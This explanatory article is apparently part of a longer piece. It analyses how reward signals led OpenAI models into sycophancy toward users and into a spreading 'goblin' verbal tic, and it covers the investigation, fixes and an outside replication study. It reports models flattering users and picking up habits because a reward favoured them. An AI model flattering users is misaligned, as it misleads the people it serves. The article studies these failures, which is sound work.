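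At least some releases from other companies now include tests for sycophancy. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 5.5, in which the model scored 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 1.77 for its predecessor. Each score is an average over about 4,000 automated investigations. The scores rank the two models under one procedure but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter flattery.

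OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

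The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain problems that continued through the spring and summer. If flattery contributed to those cases, most of it must have come from other versions.

### The goblins

In its first post, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities because "a single default can't capture every preference". It later offered one called Nerdy. In the system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and it trained its models with a reward for doing this well.

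According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first sign of trouble came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that nobody was very worried.

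With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, employees and users noticed a much larger increase. This time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

That left a third of the mentions in conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI explains how a habit can spread beyond the setting that rewarded it in five steps:

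1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word in more of the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

The second step can happen even when the training algorithm works correctly. Suppose a model writes four explanations of a software bug, and the playfulness reward scores them 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The last one, which calls the bug a goblin, is the only answer above the average of 0.65, so training makes it more likely. The score doesn't show which features raised it, so training reinforces the joke, the sentence structure and the word "goblin" together.

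The fourth step lets the habit build up from one model to the next. Suppose a model uses the word in 1 of 1,000 answers and each round of rewards doubles the rate. Every new model that starts from clean data ends at 2 in 1,000, but if each one learns from the previous model's answers and starts at its final rate, the fourth ends at 16 in 1,000. Removing the reward then stops the doubling, but the fifth model still starts at 16 in 1,000. The fine-tuning examples also need not include the Nerdy prompt, so a habit learned under one personality can become part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

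### How OpenAI found the source

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared how each reward had scored answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that answers with these words scored higher only because they came from easier tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

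OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it checked. Sixteen out of 21 datasets, for example, would give that percentage and would be fairly unlikely by chance. The comparison also can't show whether the reward responded to the word itself or to the generally sillier answers in which goblins tended to appear. Replacing "goblin" with "fault" in the same answers and scoring them again would test this directly.

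OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, to see whether the habit was spreading. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, but they can still be far apart in absolute terms. For example, if the rate with the prompt rises from 8 to 80 answers in 1,000 and the rate without it rises from 0.1 to 1, both have risen tenfold, but most users would see a goblin only if they had chosen the Nerdy personality.

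Figures from actual use fit less well. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that use of "goblin" rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If the habit was spreading in proportion, the default rate should have risen too. The mismatch may have arisen because training prompts differ from what ordinary users ask, or because the habit could spread only once answers were reused to train a later model. The next model, GPT-5.5, did mention the creatures more than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

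### The fixes, and a habit that outlived them

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. The filtering required some care because, although a search had identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics, most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the effect immediately. When OpenAI's chief scientist asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that banned mention of six named creatures and all other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously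 relevant". The public discovered the instruction before OpenAI had given any explanation. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub earlier that week.

An instruction like this hides the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. Another habit can replace the banned one, as the font Space Grotesk did when Anthropic told Claude to avoid Inter.

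### When a rewarded habit stays where it was trained

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, tested how far such a habit spreads. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins. They trained each copy under one of 15 system prompts, then counted its mentions of goblins under the others. They did the same for three other habits, including sycophancy, which gave 120 trained models.

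How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the others, so much of the habit carried over. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was about 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt. The habit generally spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

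The Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, and ChatGPT's goblins were concentrated under it too. Another of the experiments suggests how they could have spread beyond that prompt. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so under other prompts. Averaged over three of these prompts, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reused answers could have had a similar effect if they put goblins into the fine-tuning data for ordinary conversations. This is only a parallel, because the researchers taught the habit to small models with direct examples, while OpenAI's models first picked it up from a reward.

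They also largely confined the habit to the training prompt by adding a KL penalty for any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. With Qwen, mentions under the other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Mixing in the original model's default answers as training examples worked about as well. A company that wants a playful personality can therefore probably keep most of its quirks out of the default one if it takes this precaution before the habit spreads.

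### One faithful measure and one faulty one

By all accounts, the thumbs reward measured user approval well. Better data would not have helped, because even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up clicks would score flattery above honesty whenever users preferred it. The Nerdy reward was meant to measure playfulness but also rewarded a particular word, and a more accurate measure of playfulness might have avoided the problem. Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation covered only this kind of measurement error.

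OpenAI could have predicted the flattery. Wu and colleagues cite 2023 research by Sharma and others, which found that people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views, and that training on such ratings can make answers less truthful. Nobody could reasonably have written a test for goblins in advance, but once someone suspected them, a simple word count could confirm them. Flattery is much harder to count because "great idea" is sometimes the correct answer, so a grader has to judge whether the situation deserved the model's endorsement.

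The usual metrics score one answer at a time and did not detect either problem, but staff and users who read many answers noticed both. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled the testers' warning and went ahead with the release. In November a researcher acted on a hunch and had the habit measured, but the company did not look for the cause until four months later. By then the habit was in the data for the next model, so OpenAI could not remove it there by restoring an old version, as it had done with flattery.

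### How firmly OpenAI established the causes

OpenAI called its explanation of the flattery an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. The obvious experiment would be to train the same model again without the thumbs reward and compare how often the two versions flatter. The newspaper's sources say that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports OpenAI's explanation, but the evidence still comes from inside the company. OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is better established than the cause of the flattery, because OpenAI admits the decision and employees independently told reporters about it.

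The evidence against the Nerdy reward is stronger. Goblin mentions were concentrated where the reward applied, the reward scored creature answers higher, and the rates rose together during training. Even so, OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training. It doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, and it says the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data show that the loop was possible, but not how much of the increase it caused. OpenAI removed the personality, the reward and the data at around the same time, so a later drop in goblins would not show which of the three mattered most.

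Outsiders can't easily check whether either problem persists in newer models. Wu and colleagues searched for evidence on models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics or sycophancy in the latest releases. For OpenAI's models, they found a September note with side-by-side examples of improved wording, but no figures for how often the old patterns still occur.
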